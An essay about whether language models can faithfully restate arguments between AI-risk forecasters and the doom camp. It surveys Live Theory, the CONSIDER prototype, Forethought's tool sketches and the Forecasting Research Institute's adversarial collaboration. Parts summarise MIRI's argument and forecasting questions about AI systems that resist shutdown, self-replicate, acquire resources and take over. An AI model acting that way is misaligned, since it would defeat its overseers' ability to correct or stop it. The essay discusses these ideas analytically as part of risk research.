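# Using language models to translate arguments between rival research communities

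## The two camps and what translating an argument means

An economist and an anthropologist may both want to know why a village stays poor, but each may find the other's explanation irrelevant because they disagree about what an explanation should contain. Some people have suggested that language models could help by restating each side's arguments in the other side's terms. However, a version that persuades new readers may no longer be the original argument. The dispute over the risks of advanced AI is a good case to examine because both sides have set out their reasoning at length and in public. Each side is a camp, meaning a research community that shares methods, vocabulary and standards of evidence on a disputed question.

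A language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers adjust its billions of numerical parameters until it is good at predicting the next token (a word or fragment of a word) across an enormous body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions. A user who wants an essay restated might write a prompt containing the essay, a description of the intended readers and a request to rewrite it for them. The model computes a probability for every possible next token given all the text so far, and the program picks one, appends it and repeats the process until the new version is complete. Many current models first generate working text, which may list the essay's premises or criticise a draft. The original essay therefore influences every word of the result, but no step guarantees that the result keeps the same premises or supports the same conclusion.

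### The forecasting camp and the doom camp

The forecasting camp approaches AI risk through explicit probabilities, trends, questions that can later be scored, and base rates (how often an outcome occurred in comparable past cases). Its best-known figure is Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who wrote *Superforecasting* with Dan Gardner. The Forecasting Research Institute runs studies in this tradition, including a tournament on AI risk. In that tournament, forecasters with strong track records put the chance of AI-caused human extinction by 2100 at 0.38% and AI experts put it at 3%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*. The camp's typical texts are tournament reports and long documents full of historical frequencies.

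Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, gives a good example of the reasoning about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do roughly whatever a human mind can. Freitas-Groff collected reference classes, which are sets of events that the arrival of superhuman AGI might belong to, and estimated how often their members end in disaster. One class consists of inventions that seemed threatening when they were new. None of them has wiped out humanity, so the raw frequency is zero, which is a poor estimate when the list is short. Freitas-Groff therefore starts from a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, a standard way to express near-ignorance about a rate. After *n* inventions and no extinctions, the average estimate of the rate is 0.5/(*n* + 1), so ten harmless inventions would give about 4.5%. Freitas-Groff's own lists gave figures from 0.61% to 6.33%. The share of species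 that die out when a much more capable species appears averages 6.69%, while known threats to humanity such as asteroids and bioterrorism average about 0.005%. Together, the classes give a starting probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6 that AGI causes human extinction by 2070. Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough and concedes that the figures for inventions depend heavily on the initial distribution, because nobody has observed a human extinction.

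The doom camp is the people who think, mainly on theoretical grounds, that building superhuman AI with present methods would probably end in catastrophe. The label is shorthand, and not everyone it covers accepts it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), are the camp's most prominent members, and their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is its best-known text. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) is a shorter statement of the camp's position.

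MIRI's core argument is about how a more capable agent would behave. An AI that can finish long and difficult tasks has to keep steering toward an outcome as circumstances change, much as the chess program Stockfish plays to win whatever its opponent tries. Human interference and shutdown are both obstacles for such a system. Almost any goal is more likely to be achieved if the system pursuing it is still running, so it would have a reason to avoid shutdown even without an instinct for self-preservation. Resources and influence also help with most goals. MIRI therefore argues that an AI far more capable than people, and with the wrong goals, would come into conflict with them and win. MIRI adds that developers "grow" an AI through training and do not design its goals directly, and that training tends to produce proxies for the intended goal that later diverge from it. It compares this to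 evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced creatures with a taste for sugar and fat. That taste served them well until junk food became available. MIRI concludes that, unless governments intervene, extinction is "the default outcome".

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who oppose the doom argument, complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the AI safety community has a central figure in Yudkowsky but no standard argument or single text to answer. Anyone who wants to restate the doom argument therefore has to choose a version first.

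People in the forecasting camp share a method, while people in the doom camp share a conclusion, so a person can belong to both. Some forecasters who work with trends and explicit odds expect a high risk. One is Daniel Kokotajlo, whose group, the AI Futures Project, builds numerical models of AI progress. A more recent example is Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI from human feedback and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. Opening the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November, Christiano spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. In the definition that followed, quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), AI systems pursuing goals would be in charge on Earth, and a person who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano put the risk over those three years at "something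 like a coin flip" if development went ahead as fast as possible.

A week later, in the interview that Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*, Christiano put the risk of a takeover over the next year nearer 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. The two sets of figures are compatible because they cover different periods and assume different conduct by the developers. Christiano based his estimate partly on recent progress. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results from AI systems in about a month. His conclusion is close to the doom camp's, but he states it as the forecasting camp would, with a time limit and odds, and a 50% chance is still well below what MIRI expects.

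### Outside view, inside view and P(doom)

Forecasters call reasoning from a reference class the outside view, and reasoning from the details of the case the inside view. The standard evidence for the outside view comes from experiments on planning. Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline finished one day before it, which is also when they remembered finishing earlier essays. They would have predicted better by relying on their record instead of their plans. Freitas-Groff cites Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, who wrote in 1993 that the outside view is much more likely to give a realistic estimate when people apply both methods with equal skill. On this account, the best forecasters start from a base rate and adjust it.

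Yudkowsky accepts the lesson for homework but rejects it for AI. In an exchange with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky (2005) argued in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* that an outside view needs data close to repeated, independent draws from one source, and that no past situation resembles the arrival of AI closely enough. He developed the point in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. A forecaster can learn a good deal about the next essay from hundreds of past ones, because roughly the same forces are at work each time. Nobody has such a record for an AI that improves itself, so people pick whichever reference class suits them. Hanson put AI in a series with the appearance of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and projected an economy that doubles every week or two. Another writer put it among prophecies of a new world, which have allegedly never come true. Yudkowsky said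 he could as easily choose the origin of life. He called this "reference class tennis" and preferred to reason about causes, even if that gave only weak and vague predictions.

Freitas-Groff answers that a reference class should start a discussion rather than settle it, and that looking at a range of classes at least shows which comparisons someone must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. This is partly convincing, because most of the classes do not support a probability of doom above one half, so anyone who goes higher has to argue that AI is unlike them. But the estimates differ by a factor of more than a thousand, so the result depends mostly on which class one chooses, which is the problem Yudkowsky raised.

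The two terms have also drifted in meaning. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, observed that "outside view" had originally meant reasoning from reference classes and had come to cover trend extrapolation, deference to expert surveys and even the feeling that an idea sounds like science fiction. One well-known model of AI timelines appeared on both his list of outside views and his list of inside views. He advised people to drop the terms and name the method they were using. A commenter defended a looser version of the distinction, in which outside-view reasoning is about patterns and inside-view reasoning is about mechanisms. That version fits the two sample arguments well, because Freitas-Groff counts cases and MIRI describes how a certain kind of system would work.

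P(doom) is a person's probability that AI will lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. The forecasting camp treats giving such a number as an ordinary way to state a belief. The LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces a thread in which Yudkowsky asks people to stop trading these numbers. He objects that a useful probability depends on what people do, and that people with the same number may have wildly different pictures of the world. Suppose one person thinks catastrophe is 90% likely if companies race and 10% likely if governments halt them, and considers both courses equally likely. A second person thinks catastrophe is 50% likely whatever governments do. Both have a P(doom) of 50%, but only the first has a reason to campaign for a halt. Yudkowsky also thinks that demanding a number can distort rough intuitions, that most people lack the training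 to give one meaningfully, and that the number now serves as something like an astrological sign. He would rather ask what minimum policy would prevent extinction.

Several commenters disagreed. One thought it would be crazy to discuss AI takeover without giving a bottom-line estimate. Others found Yudkowsky's question unclear because it didn't specify whose policy it meant or how sure prevention must be. *In partial defence of p(doom)* treats the number as a quick way for two people to find out that they disagree, after which they can look for the reason. MIRI's research leadership does offer a figure, and would put extinction at "upward of 90%" without an aggressive policy response. This is the kind of conditional probability that Yudkowsky asks for. The distrust is mostly of a bare number used in place of an argument.

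### Arguments, frames and restatements

An argument consists of a claim, premises offered in its support, and an inference from the premises to the claim. In Freitas-Groff's argument from inventions, the premises are that many inventions once looked threatening, that none caused extinction, and that AGI is another such invention. The inference is statistical, from a group's record to a new member's prospects. MIRI's premises are about what pursuing a goal requires and what training produces, and its inference follows a mechanism from cause to effect. A critic can accept an argument's premises and still reject its inference. Yudkowsky, for example, does not dispute Hanson's dates for farming and industry but denies that we can infer much about AI from them.

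Whether an inference counts as good depends partly on the frame, meaning the concepts, background assumptions and standards of evidence a camp uses to state its arguments. A restatement is a new version of an argument, written for readers who use another frame. For the forecasting camp, MIRI's point about shutdown might become the claim that, as AI systems take on longer tasks, they will work around attempts to stop them in a growing share of trials, and that a forecaster can extrapolate this rate to more capable systems. Readers in that camp could score this claim. But MIRI also holds that many of the dangers do not show up in weaker systems, so if the share stayed flat, that would be strong evidence against the restatement but hardly any against the original. The restatement adds a premise that MIRI rejects, and so it loses some fidelity, which is the degree to which a restatement keeps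 the original's claims and the reasons for them.

Restating an argument for another camp differs from translating between natural languages. A physicist who reads a French paper in English expects the same data and derivation, and judges them by the same standards as a French colleague. A translator who swapped one piece of evidence for another would have made a mistake. Someone who restates an argument for another camp usually stays within one language, but may have to change the examples, spell out assumptions or find a different kind of support, because the original support carries little weight with the new readers. Such changes are easy to miss when every word is familiar. Christiano told the Toronto audience that for most people in the room the likeliest cause of death was an AI accident. The headline of Gibbs (2026), *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, extends this to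 every reader. In Wells's subtitle, a top researcher says that AI "will probably kill most of us", but in the lecture Christiano put a takeover at about even odds, on the fastest course, and called it reasonably likely that many people would then die.

People wanted arguments translated before they thought of using a machine to do it. By April 2024 someone had posted the question *What are good "translated arguments" or arguments in need of translation?* on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The writer recalled earlier discussions of arguments that had failed to reach their audience because they were in "a different conceptual language" or had the wrong "vibe". The writer asked for examples of well-translated arguments, for arguments that still needed translating, and for advice on writing arguments that wouldn't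 need it. The post did not mention AI, and nobody answered it.

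## What has been proposed, and the argument for it

Most people who have proposed using AI to carry ideas between groups had groups other than the forecasting and doom camps in mind. Some want a model to rewrite an idea for each new reader. Others want it to play the opponent in a private conversation, which is not strictly translation but still requires the model to present one side's case to the other.

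### Live Theory

The most ambitious proposal is Live Theory, which describes how researchers might share ideas once AI is cheap and widespread. Sahil originated it and is developing it with a group called Groundless, mainly for conceptual research on AI safety.

Live Theory begins with a criticism of formal systems. Researchers usually share an idea by putting it into a common form, such as an equation, which strangers can use without knowing how anyone arrived at it. Live Theory's proponents credit this practice with most of modern science and industry, but they argue that a form made for everyone suits nobody especially well, like clothes in standard sizes. Users can adjust a theory through its parameters, but only in the ways its author foresaw. Someone who wants a legal system or a programming language for unusual local needs has to start almost from nothing, so people tend to keep the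 system they have and change the problem to fit it.

Proponents think language models offer a solution because they make "interpretative labour", the work of translating an insight from one context to another, much easier. A researcher could contribute an idea as equations, a drawing or a recorded conversation, and a model would convert it into whatever form the next person needs, when they need it.

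In the main example, an economist would write a "book-prompt" instead of a textbook, with pointers to the important results and the intuitions behind them. A reader would add their background and any special requests, such as humor, and a model would generate a full textbook from both. One reader might get an elementary course with examples from history and art, and another a refresher on applications to finance. The system could also transfer a reader's comments on one version to another reader's version. MIRI could similarly publish the core of its argument about goals and shutdown once, and let a model write one version for forecasters and another for philosophers.

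Sahil compares a shared formalism to a universal language imposed on a whole society, and prefers good translation between local languages. If learning something new is easy, people no longer have to rely on what they already have in common. Adiga, who builds software for the project, describes this as generalising by inclusion. An ordinary definition keeps what several contexts share and excludes the rest. Deception by AI systems, for example, interests both researchers who study a model's internal workings and researchers who test its behaviour, but Adiga sees no reasonable single definition that would serve both groups. Live Theory would keep the informal insight and generate a separate formalism for each group.

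P(doom) is the closest the two AI risk camps come to a shared formalism, and Yudkowsky says it hides differences. Adiga has this kind of loss in mind. But a common form also lets people check each other's work. If every reader has a personal version of an argument, two readers who disagree may find it hard to tell whether they are judging the same argument. Live Theory's proponents expect this question, and answer that the versions are one theory in the way that an adaptive textbook is one book. That answer is reasonable for an economics textbook, because economists can check each version against the rest of economics, but it is less reassuring for an argument whose content is itself in dispute.

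The proponents think translation can convey an insight only if the source already contains it. Einstein's working notes contained a great deal of physics before they contained the final equations, so a good interpreter could have learned a lot from them, but could have learned nothing from a random squiggle on a whiteboard. The proponents expected people to supply the deep ideas because they predicted a short period in which AI would be cheap, fast and only mildly creative. Recent mathematical results from AI systems make this prediction look doubtful. Cheap translation may be just as useful as before, but it is harder to argue that the ideas must come from people.

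### The prototype

Adiga's software, Live Conversational Threads, is an attempt to implement part of this vision. It divides a live research conversation into threads that can stand on their own, then draws them as a graph. Each node is a thread with a summary of the discussion, and each arrow shows how one topic relates to another. When participants sense progress or a possible insight, they mark the place by saying so aloud or through the interface. Another researcher who wants to use the insight describes their interests or the problem they are working on. A language model then combines the marked thread with this description to generate a formalism for that researcher.

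In Adiga's demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.7 produced a causal loop diagram, which shows how the quantities in a system raise or lower one another. DeepSeek Prover v2 wrote a mathematical proof for a selected thread. Another model, Kimina Prover, used that proof to generate one that the proof checker Lean verified. These models date from early 2025, and Adiga expected the quality of the mathematics to improve.

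Better mathematics would solve only part of the problem, because Lean can check that a conclusion follows from a formal statement but not that the statement expresses what the speaker meant. Adiga quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who says that experienced mathematicians reason largely through intuition, "which is then translated (possibly incorrectly) into formal mathematical language". Mathematicians who formalise their own intuitions can compare the two. In Live Conversational Threads, the recipient of the formalism may never have met the person who had the idea, and Adiga describes no step at which the speaker approves the result. People tried the prototype at two research retreats, but Adiga gives no figures on how often the formalisms were right or useful. A colleague is working on the related problem of whether a formalism is relevant to the situation where someone applies it.

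Researchers can also try this kind of translation with an ordinary chatbot. Practical Ethics' *Bridging the Gaps* (2025) describes a small experiment by a philosopher who thought that ethics, empirical research and policy had too little to do with one another. The philosopher used Claude to extract the empirical claims and policy implications of a paper they had co-written. This is a much more modest task than rebuilding an argument in a new frame, but unlike in Adiga's design, a co-author of the original was there to notice mistakes.

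### What does "sensitivity" mean?

When Sahil presented Live Theory on LessWrong, readers mostly liked it but found it vague. Its central term is "sensitivity", a quality Sahil wants in both theories and AI systems. One admirer asked what exactly the word meant.

Another reader doubted that a dangerous AI would lack sensitivity, because a superintelligence with the wrong goals could be extremely responsive to its surroundings and use everything it noticed to pursue those goals. Sahil agreed that such responsiveness could make things worse, and gave a definition of sensitivity that excludes it. Under this definition, someone is sensitive to a thing if its meaningfulness moves them to a caring response, so an AI that acts only on its own goals is insensitive to other people's, however much it knows about them. The reader accepted the definition but suggested a separate word, perhaps "adaptability",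 for the narrower ability, and pointed out that someone can fully understand what another person means by "good" and do the opposite.

In reply, Sahil accepted that there may be no single formal definition of sensitivity and suggested that near-future research tools might make a "live" definition possible. This fits the rest of Live Theory, but readers would have to wait for the tools to supply the concept needed to judge those same tools.

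The critic's distinction matters for translation too. A model can adapt MIRI's argument to forecasters by using their vocabulary and favourite examples, and leave out whatever they would find hard to accept. It would then serve the forecasters and do MIRI a disservice.

A third reader asked for a clearer statement of the core arguments and received a list of short claims. According to the list, people have so far spread insights by copying fixed structures such as equations. Cheap AI can turn informal instructions into formal ones, as when it writes code from a comment, so insights can now spread without a fixed structure. The list is clearer than the longer expositions, and it makes a gap in the argument easier to see. A programmer can run a model's code to find out whether it works, but there is no such simple test for a restated insight.

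### Private practice with an opposing view

Live Theory is for people who want to use each other's ideas, but many opponents would rather avoid each other. *Bridging the Divide* (Willis et al., 2026) proposes that language models could help by creating "low-risk epistemic spaces", where a person can test reasons, rehearse arguments and explore an opposing view with a model, without the personal risks of arguing with another person.

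The paper covers two kinds of difficult disagreement. In socially fraught disagreements, people stay silent because they fear for their reputation or feelings. Practising with a model lowers that risk, and the model can take over some of the explaining that mostly falls on marginalised people. In deep disagreements, the sides start from different frameworks. The model can point out where the frameworks diverge, help users notice how they are reasoning, and relay information between parties who might have an incentive to mislead each other if they communicated directly.

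Yudkowsky's dispute with Hanson over reference classes is deep in this sense, because they disagree about what counts as evidence. A model that pointed this out early would have saved them some time. It would not have made Hanson's argument acceptable to Yudkowsky, though it might have shown both of them why that was difficult. Willis and co-authors likewise say that a model can lower the barriers to democratic dialogue but never properly replace it.

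A published reply, *Bridging Divides and Building Resilience*, treats the proposal as a valuable tool against epistemic bubbles, in which people do not meet opposing views, but raises three challenges. People may not want to use the practice space. What they learn there may not carry over to real discussions. And they may still fear the professional and social consequences of speaking up. The last challenge could apply strongly to research camps, because a researcher whose colleagues and funders all belong to one camp has the same reasons to keep quiet after practising with a chatbot. The reply therefore also recommends wider measures, including institutions that protect legitimate dissent.

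Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, took up the idea of a low-risk space and built a prototype called CONSIDER. It is for disputes over subjects such as abortion, immigration and war, where people's opinions are often tied to their identity and the sides may also disagree about whose expertise to trust.

The user chooses a topic and narrows it to a concrete question, such as whether a particular action in a war was justified. An AI agent asks what the user believes, why, and how strongly, and writes a summary for the user to confirm or correct. A second agent uses the summary to write a profile of a realistic opponent, including the opponent's core values, the commitments they would not give up and their main reason for rejecting the user's position. A third agent argues with the user as this opponent and tries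 to find out whether they differ about facts or about which values should come first. Finally, other models analyse the transcript and show the user where the two positions agreed, how much uncertainty the user acknowledged and which moral considerations came up most.

The profile is meant to keep the opponent's views consistent. Without it, the model might gradually shift toward the user's wording and assumptions, and the user would end up arguing with a version of their own view.

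Hohnen-Ford and colleagues intend CONSIDER to clarify the user's values, whether or not the user moves closer to the other side. They draw on John Stuart Mill's defence of disagreement in *On Liberty*. Mill argued that an opposing view may be true or partly true, and that even a false one can help people understand why they hold their own. They do not count a change of opinion as success, because someone who moves from 7 to 4 on a scale of views about immigration may have reconsidered, but may also be tired or deferring to the machine.

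This purpose affects what the model has to get right. The model builds the opponent from the user's position and never consults a text by a real opponent. A forecaster who used a similar tool to learn about the doom camp might get a thoughtful critique of forecasting that had little in common with MIRI's position. At best the critique would be a steelman, the strongest version of a view, whether or not its holders would accept it. An adversarial collaboration avoids this problem because real opponents work out where they differ and what evidence would settle the matter. Researchers have reported one with AI assistance in the journal PNAS.

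Sixteen experts tried CONSIDER in February 2026 and identified many risks in their discussion. Users might come to prefer the program to people, adopt its phrasing as their own, treat the conversation as a contest, or leave with stronger convictions. The opponents it generates might seem diverse but represent only a narrow range of moral views. The prototype cannot look up evidence, which would be a serious handicap in the AI risk dispute because forecasters rely heavily on data. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues have described the design but have not yet tested whether it clarifies anyone's values.

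### Forethought's design sketches

*Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) lists nineteen tools that Forethought, a research organisation, would like people to build with near-term AI. Most do not translate anything. Several, which Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) covers in detail, would help readers decide what to trust by adding context to misleading posts, highlighting manipulative rhetoric, scoring public figures on their past statements and tracing claims back to their sources. Automated negotiation and arbitration would produce a deal or a ruling, which people can accept without understanding each other's reasons. "Ambient superforecasting" would answer any question with expert-level probabilities, and so would give its answers only in the forecasting camp's terms. A button that compares a citation with the text it cites, one of the smaller ideas, could help to check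 translations, because the same comparison could work for a restatement and its original.

The closest proposed tool is "fast facilitation", from Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*. A model would interview each of 3 to 300 people in private, then map the considerations and the points on which they agree and disagree. It would send them a summary to approve or complain about, and revise its proposals until it found statements or next steps with as much support as possible.

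If members of both AI risk camps took part, each camp could correct the account of its own position before the other relied on it. Neither Live Conversational Threads nor CONSIDER gives the absent party that chance. But a search for wide support could encourage flattening, the loss of distinctions when a model turns specific arguments into general or hedged ones. For example, "Advanced AI carries serious risks" would win broad approval, but readers would not learn from it what MIRI thinks. Forethought considers the tool technically feasible but is not sure that existing models can accurately map any live discussion.

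Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) uses the word "translator" for tools that would adapt material to a particular learner, but mentions them only as a possible component of a larger teaching system. It gives more detail on "deep briefing", in which a model would prepare someone for a decision by presenting the main tradeoffs in several framings. A minister could use such a briefing to see how a forecaster and MIRI would each frame AI risk, but would still have to trust that the model had framed each case correctly.

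### The argument for translation

The proposals have different purposes, but together they suggest a common case for translating arguments between camps. For the AI risk dispute, it has four premises:

1. Misunderstanding is an important part of what keeps the camps apart.
2. Someone can state a camp's argument in the other camp's frame without losing what matters in it.
3. Language models can do this faithfully.
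4. People who read the restatement will reason better about the dispute than they would have done without it.

Using language models to restate each camp's arguments should improve the debate if all four are true, but the case is much weaker if any one is false. Forecasters may understand MIRI very well and still think it is wrong. MIRI's argument may depend on standards of evidence that forecasters do not share. Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, described this difficulty and compared moving between rival theories to translation. A model may distort an argument that a skilled person could restate accurately. And a forecaster may read a faithful version and only become better at dismissing it.

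Live Theory relies mostly on the claims that ideas can cross between frames and that models can translate them. Its proponents complain that good ideas remain stuck where they arose, and are not especially concerned with opponents who misunderstand each other. Adiga also accepts different formalisms of one insight that have only a family resemblance. This makes ideas easier to translate, but formalisms that merely resemble each other can support different conclusions. That may be fine for researchers looking for inspiration, but it would be a serious fault in a restatement meant to tell forecasters why MIRI expects extinction.

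Willis and co-authors rely more on the claim that people fail to learn what their opponents think, although in socially fraught disagreements they blame fear more than vocabulary. Their argument also requires private practice to improve people's reasoning, so the reply's doubt about whether the improvement carries over to real discussions seriously weakens it. CONSIDER depends almost entirely on the claim that private practice improves reasoning. By Mill's reasoning, a user could benefit from arguing with an opponent whom nobody in the doom camp would recognise.

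Fast facilitation assumes that groups contain agreement they have not noticed, so it works only if misunderstanding is common. It relies less on the model getting everything right the first time, because the participants can correct it. The philosopher who used Claude on a co-written paper was protected from the model's mistakes in the same way, on a smaller scale.

A more modest argument is that translation could help even if misunderstanding is not a major cause of the dispute. The two camps may already understand each other's conclusions but not which of the supporting reasons matter most. A faithful restatement could help them find a crux, a question whose answer would change someone's view on the main dispute. They might disagree just as much afterwards, but they would have a better idea of what to investigate. The argument must still keep its meaning when put in the other camp's terms,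 and the model must restate it accurately. If either condition fails, both camps could end up investigating the wrong question.

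## Whether the camps disagree because they misunderstand each other

If misunderstanding causes much of the camps' disagreement, people from both sides who spend weeks learning each other's arguments should end up closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute has come closest to testing this, starting with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either specialists in subjects such as AI and nuclear war or superforecasters, people with proven records of predicting events. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the tournament rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts, but that neither group persuaded the other of much. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, and the median superforecaster at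 about 2%.

Some readers thought the participants had not understood the case for AI risk. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many had barely encountered the arguments before and had too little time to absorb them, since they had to discuss a dozen other questions in the same couple of months. Others complained that the discussions had petered out and that few of the experts knew much about machine learning.

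### Eight weeks of argument

The institute answered these complaints with an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) and in a 2025 journal version in *Risk Analysis*. They recruited eleven sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had given good reasons. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. They also recruited eleven "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended or approved the experts in the concerned group.

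The sceptics first read a series of essays on why this century might be unusually important, and most of them questioned AI risk experts in three seminars. Both groups argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Moderators led about 35 of these calls. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

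The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Some readers disputed this definition. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

The gap between the medians therefore shrank by a fifth, but little of this was due to the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, one because they had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, and one because they had come to think a takeover without an existential catastrophe was more likely. The sixth gave no reason. Among the sceptics, about as many lowered their estimates as raised them, and the group's mean fell slightly.

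Such stubbornness may be a little unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes a survey of researchers from other adversarial collaborations. About 34% said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. Many in the last group thought both theories had improved, which a single probability would not show.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement:

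1. The groups had not engaged with or understood each other's arguments.
2. They expected different things to happen by 2030.
3. They expected different things to happen in the longer run.
4. They had different worldviews, which affected much more than their opinions about AI.

The researchers found moderate evidence against the first explanation and little support for the second. The other two did better.

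### Who judged the summaries?

The evidence against misunderstanding comes mainly from a survey at the end of the project, in which Rosenberg and colleagues asked all the participants for the three best arguments on each side. The researchers compared each group's account of its own case with the other group's account of it, and judged that the two accounts mostly matched. Both groups wrote, for example, that sceptics think extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the arguments for danger are mostly theoretical. Both also wrote that concerned people point to rapid progress, careless incentives, and the difficulty of alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend.

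The participants did not judge these summaries, and nobody asked them directly during the project whether the other group understood their arguments. Seven sceptics and six concerned participants said they were satisfied with the other group in general, while one sceptic and three concerned participants said they were dissatisfied. Some added that the other group misunderstood them.

The published lists also differ in a few important places. The sceptics argued that 2100 is too soon for AI to be dangerous enough to cause extinction, even if it becomes so eventually. The list drawn from the concerned group's summaries of the sceptical case omits this argument, although timing turned out to be one of the largest differences between the groups. The concerned group argued that humanity's survival would require many things to go right, which the sceptics left out of their version of the concerned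 case. The sceptics' version also put much more weight on a precautionary argument, that people should prepare for terrible outcomes even when they are unlikely. This is a natural reason to worry if you put the risk at 0.1%, but someone who puts it at 25% would hardly need it. The sceptics may have replaced some of the concerned group's case with the argument they would have found most persuasive themselves.

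Listing three arguments is also a fairly easy test. A sceptic can write that alignment is hard without knowing why MIRI thinks so. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that there may be a deeper level of understanding that takes longer to reach. Their survey makes gross ignorance an unlikely cause of the disagreement, but it provides little evidence about smaller errors.

### What would change their minds

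The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the researchers turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all about events before 2030. For each event, participants estimated how likely it was and how likely an AI catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers worked out the remaining number from the rule that today's estimate must equal the average of the two possible later estimates, weighted by their chances:

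P(catastrophe) = P(event) × P(catastrophe if it happens) + P(no event) × P(catastrophe if it doesn't)

Suppose Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that an AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and that the risk would then be 28%. To be consistent, she must put the risk at 15.7% if this doesn't happen. A question's value of information is how much someone should expect the answer to change their estimate. The researchers measured it on a logarithmic scale because they thought a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. Alice's question would have been among the better ones for the concerned group, but it is worth only about 2% as much as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

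The best question for bringing the groups closer together was similar to Alice's: would METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild"? Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to reduce the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5%. The table gives each group's median answers for this question and four others. "Risk" means the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100.

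| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
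| The median superforecaster puts extinction risk from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% / 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.1% |
| US economic growth averages 4% or more from 2023 | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

The 5% figure is small partly because of arithmetic. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% estimate already contributes the full 0.1%. A sceptic should therefore expect to move very little on average, whatever the question. But if METR did report these abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold.

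The groups also wanted to know different things. Apart from their peers' opinions, the concerned group cared most about alignment and a war between major powers, and the sceptics about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. Research that settled one group's doubts would often leave the other unmoved. The most informative question for each group, though, was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because participants assume that only surprising new information would sway peers whose reasoning they trust. This is a problem for translation, because restating an argument in familiar vocabulary does not give it a trusted colleague's endorsement.

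Even the METR question left room for misunderstanding. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether "avoid being deactivated" meant renting spare servers from several cloud companies or breaking into secure computing clusters, which would be far harder. Rosenberg and colleagues similarly note that people who expect AI to be dangerous may imagine an alarming event when they read such a question, while sceptics may imagine one that only technically meets the criteria. Careful restatement could show that two people with different forecasts have different events in mind.

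### Timing and worldview

The groups agreed much more about the distant future. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, a collapse in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years, and the median sceptic gave 30%. But the concerned group placed most of this danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the whole period. The median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

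Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of this to different starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many species that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Both starting points are reference classes, so this part of the dispute needs no translation into the forecasting camp's terms. Concerned participants were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. Sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for forecasting, so a sceptic could understand every step of MIRI's argument and still give the conclusion little weight.

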